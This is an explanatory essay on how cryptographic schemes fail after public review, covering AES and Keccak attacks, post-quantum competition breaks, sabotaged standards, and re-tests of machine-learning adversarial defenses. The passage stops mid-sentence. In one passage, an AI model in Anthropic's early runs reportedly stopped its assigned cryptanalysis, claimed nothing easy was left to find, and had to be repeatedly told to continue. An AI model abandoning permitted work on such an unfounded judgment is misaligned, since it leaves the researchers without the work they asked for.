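Other people attacked seven rounds of Rijndael before the competition ended. In 2000 Niels Ferguson and six co-authors, four of them his teammates on Twofish, refined the Square attack to take 2^120 encryptions and 2^127.997 chosen plaintexts, which is 99.8% of all possible blocks. The attack had no practical use, because someone who already had the encryptions of nearly every block could read nearly any message without the key.

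Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, wrote that improving on seven-round attacks on AES-128 had been one of the most difficult challenges in block cipher cryptanalysis for more than a decade. Their list of earlier results has nine attacks on seven rounds of AES-128 between 2000 and 2010, and none on eight rounds.

The fastest attacks since then still use the 256 plaintexts of the Square attack. The attacker follows one byte through four middle rounds and records its value for each plaintext, which gives a sequence of 256 bytes. There could be 2^2048 such sequences, but in 2008 Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk proved that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. An attacker can therefore list the possible sequences in advance, guess enough key bytes to undo the outer rounds, and check whether the resulting sequence is on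 the list. If it is, the guess is probably right. Cryptographers call this a meet-in-the-middle attack.

A list of 2^200 entries is useless against a 128-bit key, so later researchers worked on shrinking it. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir cut it to 2^127 entries in 2010. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, by Derbez, Fouque and Jean, brought time, data and memory all below 2^100 in 2013, and its attack remained the fastest for 13 years.

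The attack that beat it exploits the S-box, a table generated by a short algebraic formula. Critics had worried in 2000 that this kind of mathematical structure in Rijndael might one day help an attacker. In July 2026 Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, used the formula to compute a fingerprint of the 256-byte sequence. The fingerprint is the same whatever the value of one unknown key byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte, which divides the number of guesses by 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with several shortcuts the attack is roughly 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 one, depending on how one counts.

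Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the method. One day after Anthropic announced it, four academic cryptographers submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which exploits the same part of the S-box. They also reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack and state that the full cipher is not in danger.

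| Year | Attack on 7 of 10 rounds of AES-128 | Chosen plaintexts | Time, in encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Ferguson and others | 2^127.997 | 2^120 |
| 2007 | Zhang, Wu and Feng | 2^115.5 | 2^119 |
| 2010 | Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir | 2^103 | 2^116 |
| 2013 | Derbez and colleagues | 2^97 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | Nasr and Carlini | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

Over 26 years, the attack time fell by a factor of about a billion, but the number of rounds attacked stayed at seven. The 2026 attack would still need about two trillion times as many plaintexts as the attack that broke MAGENTA, and even that attack was far from practical.

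Nobody can run an attack of this size, so researchers have to calculate how much computation it would take, and they can get this wrong. Nasr and Carlini ran their attack from start to finish on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key, timed its main components, and used a computer to check a proof that wrong guesses rarely pass. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model needed a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, still questions whether the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

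*Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), which NIST commissioned for AES's twentieth year as a standard, examined the cipher's whole record and found a security margin of three or four rounds, depending on the key size. Cryptographers have not agreed on how much margin is enough. Mouha considered a margin of one round risky, but if a future attack broke one more round of AES, two or three would still remain. At least one cryptographer has proposed giving AES fewer rounds to make it faster.

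The computation needed also rises very steeply near the largest number of rounds attackers can break. With five rounds, an attacker can recover part of the key with about 2^21.5 encryptions, or three million, which a laptop can do easily. Seven rounds take about 2^90. For eight rounds, the best figure from Bogdanov and colleagues was 2^124.97, barely better than brute force.

### The break that changed nothing

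The same 2011 paper also describes an attack on all ten rounds. Like brute force, the attack tests every possible key. But it tests keys in groups and stores the calculations that the keys in a group share, so each test repeats only part of the cipher. The groups have a structure known as a biclique, which gave the attack its name. For AES-128 it takes 2^126.18 encryptions, which the abstract gives as 2^126.1. The saving is

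2^128 / 2^126.18 = 2^1.82 ≈ 3.5

For 192-bit and 256-bit keys, the attack is faster than brute force by factors of about 4.8 and 3.0.

Even this small saving is a break by cryptographers' strict standard. Bogdanov and colleagues joked in their conference slides that AES-128 might need to be renamed AES-126. The Register (2011) used "broken" in a headline, and so many readers complained that it added a note explaining what cryptographers mean by the word.

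The biclique attack gave nobody a practical reason to stop using AES. A machine that tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years for brute force and about 3 trillion for the biclique attack. The original attack also required someone to decrypt 2^88 ciphertexts of the attacker's choosing. Later versions dropped this requirement. Mouha lists one from 2015 that needs only two plaintexts, but it still takes 2^126.59 encryptions.

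The biclique method also seems unlikely to lead to a faster attack. Mouha points out that it is still an exhaustive search, only over fewer rounds, so it can never beat brute force by more than a small factor. When NIST reissued the AES standard in May 2023, it improved the wording but did not change the algorithm.

For 11 years, public attacks on AES-128 reached only seven of its ten rounds. Then a single paper attacked all ten, but its method was only slightly faster than trying every key. A cipher's security margin, the number of rounds that attacks have not reached, therefore means little without considering how much computation an attack on those rounds would take.

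### Attacks that need related keys

Two years earlier, Biryukov and Khovratovich (2009) had published what looked like a much more serious break of AES-256. Their attack, in *Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256*, recovered a key from all 14 rounds using 2^99.5 time and data, compared with 2^256 time for brute force. On these figures, AES-256 would be easier to break than AES-128 is by brute force. *New Attack on AES*, a post on Schneier's blog, reported the first announced complexity as 2^119, which the researchers already expected to lower.

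The result depends on the unusual assumption that the attacker can see data encrypted under several secret keys and knows, or even chooses, how those keys differ. The older standard, DES, has a simple related-key property. Flipping every bit of both the plaintext and the key flips every bit of the ciphertext. An attacker can use such properties only if the system produces keys with the right relationship. A program that picks each key at random, as Mouha recommends, won't do this. Bogdanov and colleagues call the requirement rarely practical.

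Engineers sometimes build a hash function from a block cipher by using the message as the key, however, so anyone who writes the message controls the keys. The 2009 attacks are a real reason to avoid AES-256 for that purpose. For ordinary encryption, they matter much less than timing attacks on AES software, which exploit the program rather than the cipher.

### Keccak

Attackers have made less progress against Keccak, which has 24 rounds. By 2019 cryptanalysts had produced actual collisions for five-round versions of some SHA-3 functions. In 2022 a team described a collision attack on six rounds of SHAKE128, a SHA-3 function with adjustable output length. The attack would take about 2^123.5 operations instead of 2^128. By that measure, Keccak has a security margin of 18 rounds.

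Keccak has a counterpart to the biclique attack. In 2011, before Keccak won, cryptographers showed how to build a set of about 2^1575 inputs to the full 24-round scrambling step such that the inputs XOR to zero and so do the outputs. This should be harder to do with an ideal scrambling step, and the pattern is related to the one in the Square attack. But no SHA-3 function has a security claim above 2^512, so anyone who could do that much work could already break all of them by brute force.

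### When survival counts as evidence

Failed attacks on AES or Keccak are evidence of security only if skilled people tried to break the scheme, had reason to want to succeed, and were likely to publish a successful attack.

A little probability shows why. Let w be the chance that a new cipher has a serious flaw, and let d be the chance that such a flaw, if it existed, would be public by now. If nobody has published one, the chance that the cipher has a flaw anyway is

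w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

NIST found major weaknesses in five of the 15 AES candidates, so a third is a reasonable value for w. The values of d here are invented. If d is 0.9, the absence of a published flaw reduces the chance that a cipher is weak from 33% to about 5%. If d is 0.1, the chance falls only to 31%. All the conditions must hold for d to be high, so it doesn't increase when skilled analysts keep their results secret or when amateurs publish everything they find.

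A cipher with no published attacks may have defeated a hundred experts or attracted none, and an outsider cannot tell which. Published partial attacks provide that information, because each one records who tried and how far they got. They also serve as positive controls. Before trusting a negative result, a laboratory technician checks that the test detects the disease in a sample known to have it. Similarly, cryptanalysts' methods find the known weakness in five-round AES, so when related methods fail on ten rounds, the attackers' incompetence is a less likely explanation. This check provides no evidence about methods that nobody has invented.

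The number of people who have tried to break a cipher matters as much as the complexity of the best published attack. Anthropic also used its model to attack LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. According to Anthropic, the best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work, which looks about as impractical as the seven-round attacks on AES. The model found an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. Anthropic says its analysis of the attack is unfinished, but an attack that recovers keys is easy to check. On AES, which far more people had attacked, the same model improved on earlier attacks by a factor of a few hundred, and the result was still far from practical.

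The published record also gives good evidence that researchers wanted to succeed. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir's seven-round attack was only 16 times faster than the one from 2000, though it used far fewer plaintexts, and a leading conference accepted it. A field that rewards such modest progress on a weakened cipher would reward a real break far more. Even Rijmen, one of the winner's designers, helped write a seven-round attack in 2010. He and Navid Ghaedi Bardeh presented another, based on a property that nobody had used against seven rounds before, in *New Key-Recovery Attack on Reduced-Round AES* (2022).

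A long record of failed attacks can also discourage people from trying, which makes a later lack of new attacks weaker evidence that the cipher is secure. In Anthropic's first runs, the model stopped early and reported that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. The researchers had to tell it repeatedly to keep going. Human cryptanalysts may reason the same way when deciding how to spend a year, and they have nobody telling them to continue.

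Publication is the hardest condition to establish. The papers show that many capable people publish what they find, but criminals and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* treats the US National Security Agency's private testing as evidence that AES is secure. Outsiders cannot see what the agency tried, so its testing supports AES mainly because the government still relies on the cipher, which would be reckless if its own experts knew of a practical attack.

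Secret cryptanalysis has been ahead of public research before. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, revealed that his team had known by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how differences between plaintexts spread through a cipher. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, and academics did not publish the technique until around 1990. A practical secret attack on AES-128 today would require a comparable lead. It would have to get through three more rounds than the public attacks that take substantially less work than trying every key, and also reduce the work from about 2^90 to an amount a computer could finish.

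## How often do cryptographic schemes fail after public review?

The chance that a heavily attacked cipher still has a hidden flaw depends on what share of new designs are weak, and on what share of the weak ones cryptanalysts expose in the time they have. Nobody can observe either share directly. But past competitions produced lists of schemes that looked sound at the end of a review phase, and cryptanalysts later broke some of them. Counting those cases gives a lower limit on how often review misses a serious flaw.

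### A failure rate for survivors

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts how often cryptographic schemes fail after public review, building on a simple model that Bernstein proposed earlier. Daniel J. Bernstein is a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago who has entered several competitions and organized one.

In Bernstein's model, p(M) is the chance that someone publicly breaks a new scheme within M months of its proposal. As M grows, p(M) approaches p(∞), the chance that anyone ever publicly breaks it. Bernstein optimistically assumes that the public eventually finds every attack that a real attacker would find.

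After 36 months, a scheme has a chance p(36) of having fallen already. It has a chance p(∞) − p(36) of being breakable although nobody has published an attack, and a chance 1 − p(∞) of being secure. A competition that picks its winner at random from the unbroken entries therefore picks a breakable one with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

This is the earlier hidden-flaw formula in different symbols, but here some of the values can come from the historical record. In Bernstein's invented example, cryptanalysts break 100 of 1,000 proposals in the first 36 months and another 10 by month 180. Then p(36) is 0.1 and p(∞) is at least 0.11, so the winner is breakable with a probability of at least 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. He finds it odd that cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user picks a weak key while accepting a risk above 1% that the whole standard is weak.

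He takes a real value from AES, where cryptanalysts broke five of the 15 candidates within a year, so p(12) is about 1/3. He notes that 15 ciphers are a small sample. One year of data also can't show how the curve continues.

How a competition picks its winner can also affect the chance that the winner later fails. If the organizers choose the fastest unbroken entry, the relevant failure rate is the one for fast schemes, which may be weaker because they do less work to protect the data. Bernstein allowed for this by giving faster and slower proposals separate curves, but he had no data on how much the curves differ.

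### Sixty-nine post-quantum schemes

A much larger sample came from NIST's next big competition, for public-key schemes. In these schemes, anyone can encrypt a message or check a signature with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt or sign. The public-key schemes that protect most internet traffic depend on mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, that a large quantum computer could solve. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist quantum computers, and a year later it posted 69 complete submissions.

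The attacks started immediately. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that cryptanalysts had attacked eight of the 69 schemes by the end of 2017. According to Bernstein's count, 21 had been broken by January 2019, when NIST chose schemes for the second phase. That is 30% in about 13 months, close to the AES figure. He then checked the status of the others as of November 2023.

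| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first phase | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and NIST advanced them | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 | 10% |

So a scheme that had survived a year of public attack still had at least a one in four chance of being breakable.

These figures depend on what counts as broken. Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if someone has publicly shown that it is easier to break than AES-128 is by brute force, which was the minimum security NIST required. He considers only the smallest version of each scheme that its designers proposed, as submitted in 2017. This makes the count higher than it would be for the versions people might use. For example, the original Picnic, a signature scheme, counts as broken although its designers repaired it and NIST advanced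 the repaired version.

Bernstein scores a scheme as unbroken whenever the published estimates leave room for doubt, which lowers his count of broken schemes. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking the smallest version of their scheme, which NIST later standardized, would take about 2^151 elementary logic operations, compared with NIST's figure of 2^143 for AES-128. They said this estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction, so an attack could fall below the AES-128 figure. NIST replied that such attacks need so much memory that using it adds "something like 20 to 40 bits of security". Bernstein disputes this way of counting, but he still lists Kyber as unbroken.

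Most of the 33 breaks were more serious than the biclique attack on AES, which saves an attacker almost no work. Cryptanalysts demonstrated working attacks on 20 of the schemes. They forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second, and one attack on CFPKM ran faster than the designers' implementation of the scheme. None of the breaks needed a quantum computer.

Bernstein had a stake in the competition. He helped design Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, of which NIST standardized only SPHINCS+. He and his colleagues also broke rival submissions, including HILA5, HK17 and SRTPI. He has gone to court for NIST's internal documents and accuses it of hiding how far the US National Security Agency (NSA) was involved, which NIST denies. But anyone can check his count, since he cites the attack behind every entry and published his data file. He also compared his list of first-phase breaks with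 someone else's and explained each difference.

### Did NIST advance the weaker schemes?

NIST kept 10 of the 12 schemes that were later broken, but only 18 of the 36 that have survived. Bernstein calculates that someone choosing at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing this badly.

He offers two explanations and thinks both could be true. NIST may have given more weight to speed than to security, and fast schemes may be weaker. Or cryptanalysts may have concentrated on the schemes NIST advanced, in which case the dropped schemes look safer only because fewer people attacked them. If the second explanation is right, the competition focused attention on the likely winners, as NIST had hoped.

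The calculation also assumes that schemes are broken independently of one another, which Bernstein admits is false. A single improved attack broke four of the ten because all four relied on rank-based problems, a family of problems about error-correcting codes. Two more, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were sister designs broken by one attack. If each of these groups counts as one scheme, cryptanalysts broke six of the 24 that NIST advanced and two of the 20 that it dropped. A random choice would do at least that badly about 19% of the time, so the evidence that NIST chose badly is weak. The evidence that a year of review misses many flaws is much stronger, since even with this grouping, eight of the 44 schemes that survived the review were later broken.

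NIST says that security was the most important factor in its choices and that it worked transparently. It published a status report after each phase, as its *Publications* (2017) records. In NIST's defense, advancing to the second phase only meant that a scheme deserved more study, and none of the ten that were broken became a standard. Bernstein objects that the first report doesn't explain how NIST weighed the criteria. In a talk, NIST listed the schemes it had dropped because of attacks and two it had dropped for inefficiency, but it didn't explain why it had dropped 17 others.

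### Attacks that took a decade

Researchers broke some schemes long after their designers published them. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, had reached the third phase as one of three signature finalists. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that an attacker with only a public key for the smallest second-phase version could compute the private key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

SIKE was broken even later in the competition. It was based on SIDH, a 2011 design in which each party follows a secret path from one elliptic curve (a kind of algebraic curve) to another and publishes the curve where the path ends. Each party also publishes where its path sends certain known points, so that the two can compute a shared key. SIKE had unusually small keys, Google and Cloudflare had tried it in a large experiment, and one advocate described it as "a decade unscathed". On July 5, 2022,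 NIST kept it as one of four schemes for further study.

A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the SIKEp434 version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found a similar attack. Both attacks used the extra points and a theorem about curves proved in 1997. Follow-up work recovered a secret from the largest version, which was supposed to match the security of AES-256, in 11 seconds.

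Attacks on AES have improved in small steps, so its users could see how much security margin remained. SIKE's users had no such gradual warning. Some cryptographers had expressed concern about the scheme, but the best published attacks suggested it was safe until one paper described an attack that removed nearly all of its security. A block cipher's designer can also easily increase the security margin by adding rounds. Larger parameters did not protect SIKE, because the attack used information that every version had to publish.

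MD5, the hash function whose failure helped prompt the SHA-3 competition, did not itself come from a competition. Its designer published it in 1992 and conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts warned in the 1990s that their techniques would probably lead to collisions, but nobody publicly produced one until 2004. In 2012 researchers discovered that the spyware Flame had been using MD5 collisions to forge a certificate since at least 2010. Its makers had used a variant of the published attack that was new to academics. Engineers had had years of public notice that MD5 was broken, but software that accepted it was still in use.

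### Schemes that failed after winning

The worst case for a competition is a flaw found after the organizers have chosen the scheme. In 2004 a European research network opened eSTREAM, a competition for stream ciphers, which encrypt by generating a long sequence of key-dependent bits and combining it with the message. Bernstein counts 34 submissions from 100 cryptographers. In 2008 the committee selected eight ciphers, including F-FCSR. Cryptanalysts then found a very efficient attack that needed only 13 megabytes of the cipher's output, and the committee removed F-FCSR five months after announcing the selection.

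The European project NESSIE recommended SFLASH, a fast signature scheme for smartcards, in 2003 after years of evaluation. In 2007 four cryptanalysts showed how to forge an SFLASH signature on any message in about a second, after a few minutes of preparation.

Other competitions have better records so far. Bernstein's competition, CAESAR, chose six ciphers that both encrypt a message and detect tampering. He reported that nothing had publicly gone wrong with any of them in the 43 months after the selection, but added that this did not guarantee that anyone had yet found the best attacks.

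AES has survived as a mathematical design, but reviewers made a serious mistake about its software. Rijndael's designers and NIST's final report both said that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks. The usual fast programs store the S-box in a table and look up entries whose positions depend on the key. A lookup takes less time if the entry is already in the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used parts of memory. The running time therefore reveals something about which entries the program used, and hence about the key.

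Bernstein and others demonstrated such attacks in the years after NIST issued the standard, and they have continued to cause security problems. The attacks work regardless of how many rounds the cipher has, so the security margin that cryptanalysts had measured offered no protection. Programmers can avoid the problem by writing AES without secret-dependent lookups, or by using the AES instructions built into many newer processors, but only if they know the problem exists, and the experts had told them that it didn't.

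### Too few cryptanalysts

Late breaks happen partly because very few people can do cryptanalysis and are willing to do it in public. Bernstein argues that a competition may not increase the attention each scheme gets. It draws cryptanalysts away from other targets, but it also prompts designers to submit schemes that would not otherwise exist and that also need analysis. Cutting the list of candidates concentrates effort only on the schemes that remain.

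Even the AES finalists may have had too little attention. NESSIE's experts told NIST that the effort spent on evaluating the finalists' security had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES in the 1970s. The comparison is a judgment, because the total effort by outside cryptanalysts is unknown, but the experts were cryptanalysts themselves and knew how much work their colleagues had done.

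The post-quantum competition spread cryptanalysts even more thinly. Giving each of the 69 submissions 17 person-years would have taken 1,173 person-years, or more than 1,000 cryptanalysts working full time throughout the first phase. Bernstein notes that the only comments specific to one submission, EMBLEM, during that phase were apparently about a mismatch in its software. BIG QUAKE and Round2 survived the phase, and then Mihir Bellare, Hannah Davis and Felix Günther searched the submissions for a single kind of mistake in how designers use hash functions. Their attacks on these two schemes took about as long as a legitimate decryption. Flaws this easy to exploit probably survived because nobody had looked for them.

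An attack on HAWK, a more recent signature scheme, suggests that the shortage continues. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third phase of its separate competition for additional signature schemes. In July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, the model that improved the seven-round attack on AES, had also found an attack on HAWK. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed the scheme for more than two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, and the researcher supervising it did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

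The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that reviewers had overlooked. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* says that the attack roughly halves the scheme's strength, and that the developers withdrew HAWK from the competition. Doubling the key size would have restored the strength but made the scheme less efficient than its rivals. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considered the discovery significant because it combined existing methods that researchers had not previously connected.

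Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, gives similar evidence from outside the competitions. He had AI agents propose and test attacks on published schemes, then checked the results himself. He reports that eight constructions fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. One is a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message but can be opened to any message. Each failure came from what the designers had built on top of a hard mathematical problem, not from the problem itself. He reports no attack on three other targets. The eight are not a random sample of published schemes, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show that publication alone had not led anyone to find these flaws.

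### Sabotage

The failures described so far were honest mistakes, but a standard can also fail because someone wanted it to be weak. The two best-known cases differ in how the government chose the scheme.

DES came from the first competition in modern cryptography. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) called for ciphers in 1973, and IBM supplied the winning design. In 1979 the NSA's director publicly called the accusation that the agency had weakened DES "totally false". According to an internal NSA history, parts of which became public in 2008 and 2013, officials had debated whether a public standard could resist everything except a massive brute-force attack and still be weak enough for the agency to break by sophisticated and expensive means. The agency worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against other attacks, but it also pressed for a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and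 they compromised on 56 bits.

Two outsiders, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, objected to the short DES key before the standard took effect. At a workshop in 1976, Diffie proposed a change that would allow a longer key. Representatives of two manufacturers replied that DES was already close to the limit of what would fit on a chip, and that a change might delay production by one or two years. Public review had found the weakness in time, but the reviewers had no power over the decision, and the government kept the 56-bit key.

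Dual EC DRBG, the random number generator that featured in the 2013 leaks, did not come from a competition. NIST included it in a 2006 standard that it had developed with the NSA's help. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies Q by a secret number to get its output and multiplies P by the same number to get its next internal state. If whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ, that person can multiply an output by e to get the next state and then predict every later "random" number, including users' secret keys. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits.

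Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew e, but the standard did not convincingly explain where the points came from. NIST withdrew the generator only after the leaked documents drew attention to it again. In 2014 a NIST advisory committee strongly encouraged the agency to develop standards through open competitions where appropriate.

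A competition would probably have stopped Dual EC DRBG, because it would have had to beat much faster alternatives. But DES shows that an agency can influence a competition by working with an entrant and with the organizers. Bernstein says an intelligence agency could also secretly pay consultants to enter. For CAESAR, he required every team to explain its design choices, analyze how someone could hide a weakness in the cipher, and declare that it had hidden none. A dishonest team could sign the declaration, but it would also have to invent a believable reason for every constant, and experts might catch a bad explanation.

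### Does an early break show that the process works?

Defenders of competitions can point out that SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK were all broken before NIST had standardized them. NIST had published the designs so that people would attack them, and no standard had to change when the attacks succeeded. This defense is largely right, because a break during a competition does little harm beyond embarrassing the designers, whereas a flaw in a deployed standard can expose everyone who relies on it.

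But late breaks are also a reason to trust the remaining schemes less than if cryptanalysts had found every serious flaw in the first year. In the post-quantum competition, they were still finding fatal flaws in the fifth year, including one in a finalist. They have also broken schemes after selection, including F-FCSR within five months and SFLASH four years after NESSIE recommended it.

The 25% failure rate describes schemes after one phase, and NIST's choices went through at least two more, so the rate should not be applied directly to the winners. NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017) records that the agency published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, derives from Kyber. The signature schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA derive from Dilithium and SPHINCS+. NIST also chose Falcon, whose standard was still in development in June 2026, and added HQC in March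 2025. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* describes HQC as a backup to ML-KEM. SecurityWeek had reported plans for a draft HQC standard in early 2026, but the news log in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* listed none by late October.

Nobody has published a practical attack on any of these five schemes. The most concerning result came in late 2026, when Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that its unreleased models had found. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the algorithm solves some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this family of problems. CIRG,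 a group that assessed the work, expected other researchers to improve the algorithm soon but did not know whether the improvements could ever apply to the actual standards.

If one of these schemes did fail, replacing it would be slow. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's plan for moving federal agencies to the new schemes. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, and it will disallow the old public-key schemes after 2035. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once the scheme is broken, so replacing it does not protect messages already sent.

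CIRG recommended that users continue the move but combine schemes built on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them. If each of two schemes had a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both would fail would be 0.25%. Combining the four rank-based schemes would not have given this protection, because one attack broke them all.

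## What happened when outsiders attacked published machine learning defenses?

With NIST's lists of candidates, anyone can count how many ciphers outsiders broke. Nobody has kept such a list for machine learning defenses. The closest substitutes are a few papers in which researchers rebuilt or downloaded a batch of published defenses and attacked every one. How the researchers chose the defenses matters almost as much as how many they broke.

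### Ten detectors

Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so by 2017 several designers were trying to detect such images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers published on the subject, which left little room for picking easy targets. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (small gray pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color pictures of ten kinds of object).

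Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, a test any detector should pass. Six of the ten detectors did much worse on it than their designers had reported. Several designers had tested only with weak attacks, such as one that changes the image in a single step, while Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack that adjusts the image over many steps. One detector, which examined a classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the weak attacks but only 81% of the strong ones, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

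Next they attacked with full knowledge of each detector, searching for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Five detectors made the classifier no more robust. Three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

The detector that did best ran the classifier 30 times, switched off random parts of it each time, and rejected the image if the answers varied. The first attack designed with knowledge of the detector failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A designer could have stopped there and reported a fairly strong defense. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for a fault in their attack and found that the score guiding its search varied too widely for the search to work. With a better score, 98% of their attacks succeeded. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still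 could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between adversarial and natural MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank border around every digit, where attacks leave faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

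Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers did not release their code, even when asked. They found the detector that examined inner layers very hard to train, and their copy may have been worse than the original, although it matched the original's 99% on weak attacks.

### Nine defenses from one conference

A year later Athalye and colleagues examined the 13 defense papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. They attacked the nine defenses whose designers said they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini later counted seven of the 13 as broken, two as correct and four as out of scope. One of the seven, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken, as the attack on it succeeded 45% of the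 time.

All seven defenses distorted the gradients that attack programs follow. Some contained a step with no usable gradient. Others altered the image or the model at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Two passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues got around each obstacle by replacing the unusable step with a smooth approximation, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long computation. The table lists the five defenses for which their paper reports both the designers' accuracy figure and a new one. Accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly under attack.

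| Defense | How it works | Designers' accuracy | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Converts each pixel to a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Rebuilds the image, for instance from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more typical one close to it | 46% | 9% |
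| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples made for an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

The randomization defense's designers had considered an attack that covered more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Outsiders later broke the defense by averaging over a sample of those choices.

### How thermometer encoding misled its designers

Thermometer encoding was based on the theory that classifiers are easy to fool because they respond to their input in a mostly linear way, so many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. The defense was meant to disrupt this linear response by changing how each pixel is represented in the classifier's input.

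A pixel's brightness is a number between 0 and 1. A ten-level thermometer encoding replaces it with ten digits, where digit k is 1 if the brightness is above k/10 and 0 otherwise. A brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like a thermometer filled to the sixth mark. If an attacker raises the brightness to 0.67, no digit changes, so the classifier's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. If the brightness goes from 0.69 to 0.71, the seventh digit flips at 0.7, where the gradient does not exist.

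The designers knew that ordinary attacks could not handle this, so they wrote one that worked on the encoded digits. They ran it on CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by at most 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels, and the classifier still labeled 50% correctly. When they also trained the classifier on adversarial examples from the same attack, its accuracy under attack rose to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy, so the designers had measured and reported it correctly. But the designers' attack was too weak, as another of their own results hinted. Accuracy fell to 67% when they used adversarial examples made for a different model, which an attacker could do without any access to theirs. An attacker with full access can do the same, so the full-access attack should have brought accuracy down to 67% or lower. Since it left accuracy at 80%, it must have missed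 some adversarial examples.

The new attack used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer. When it computed the gradient, it replaced each digit with a smooth ramp:

g_k(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

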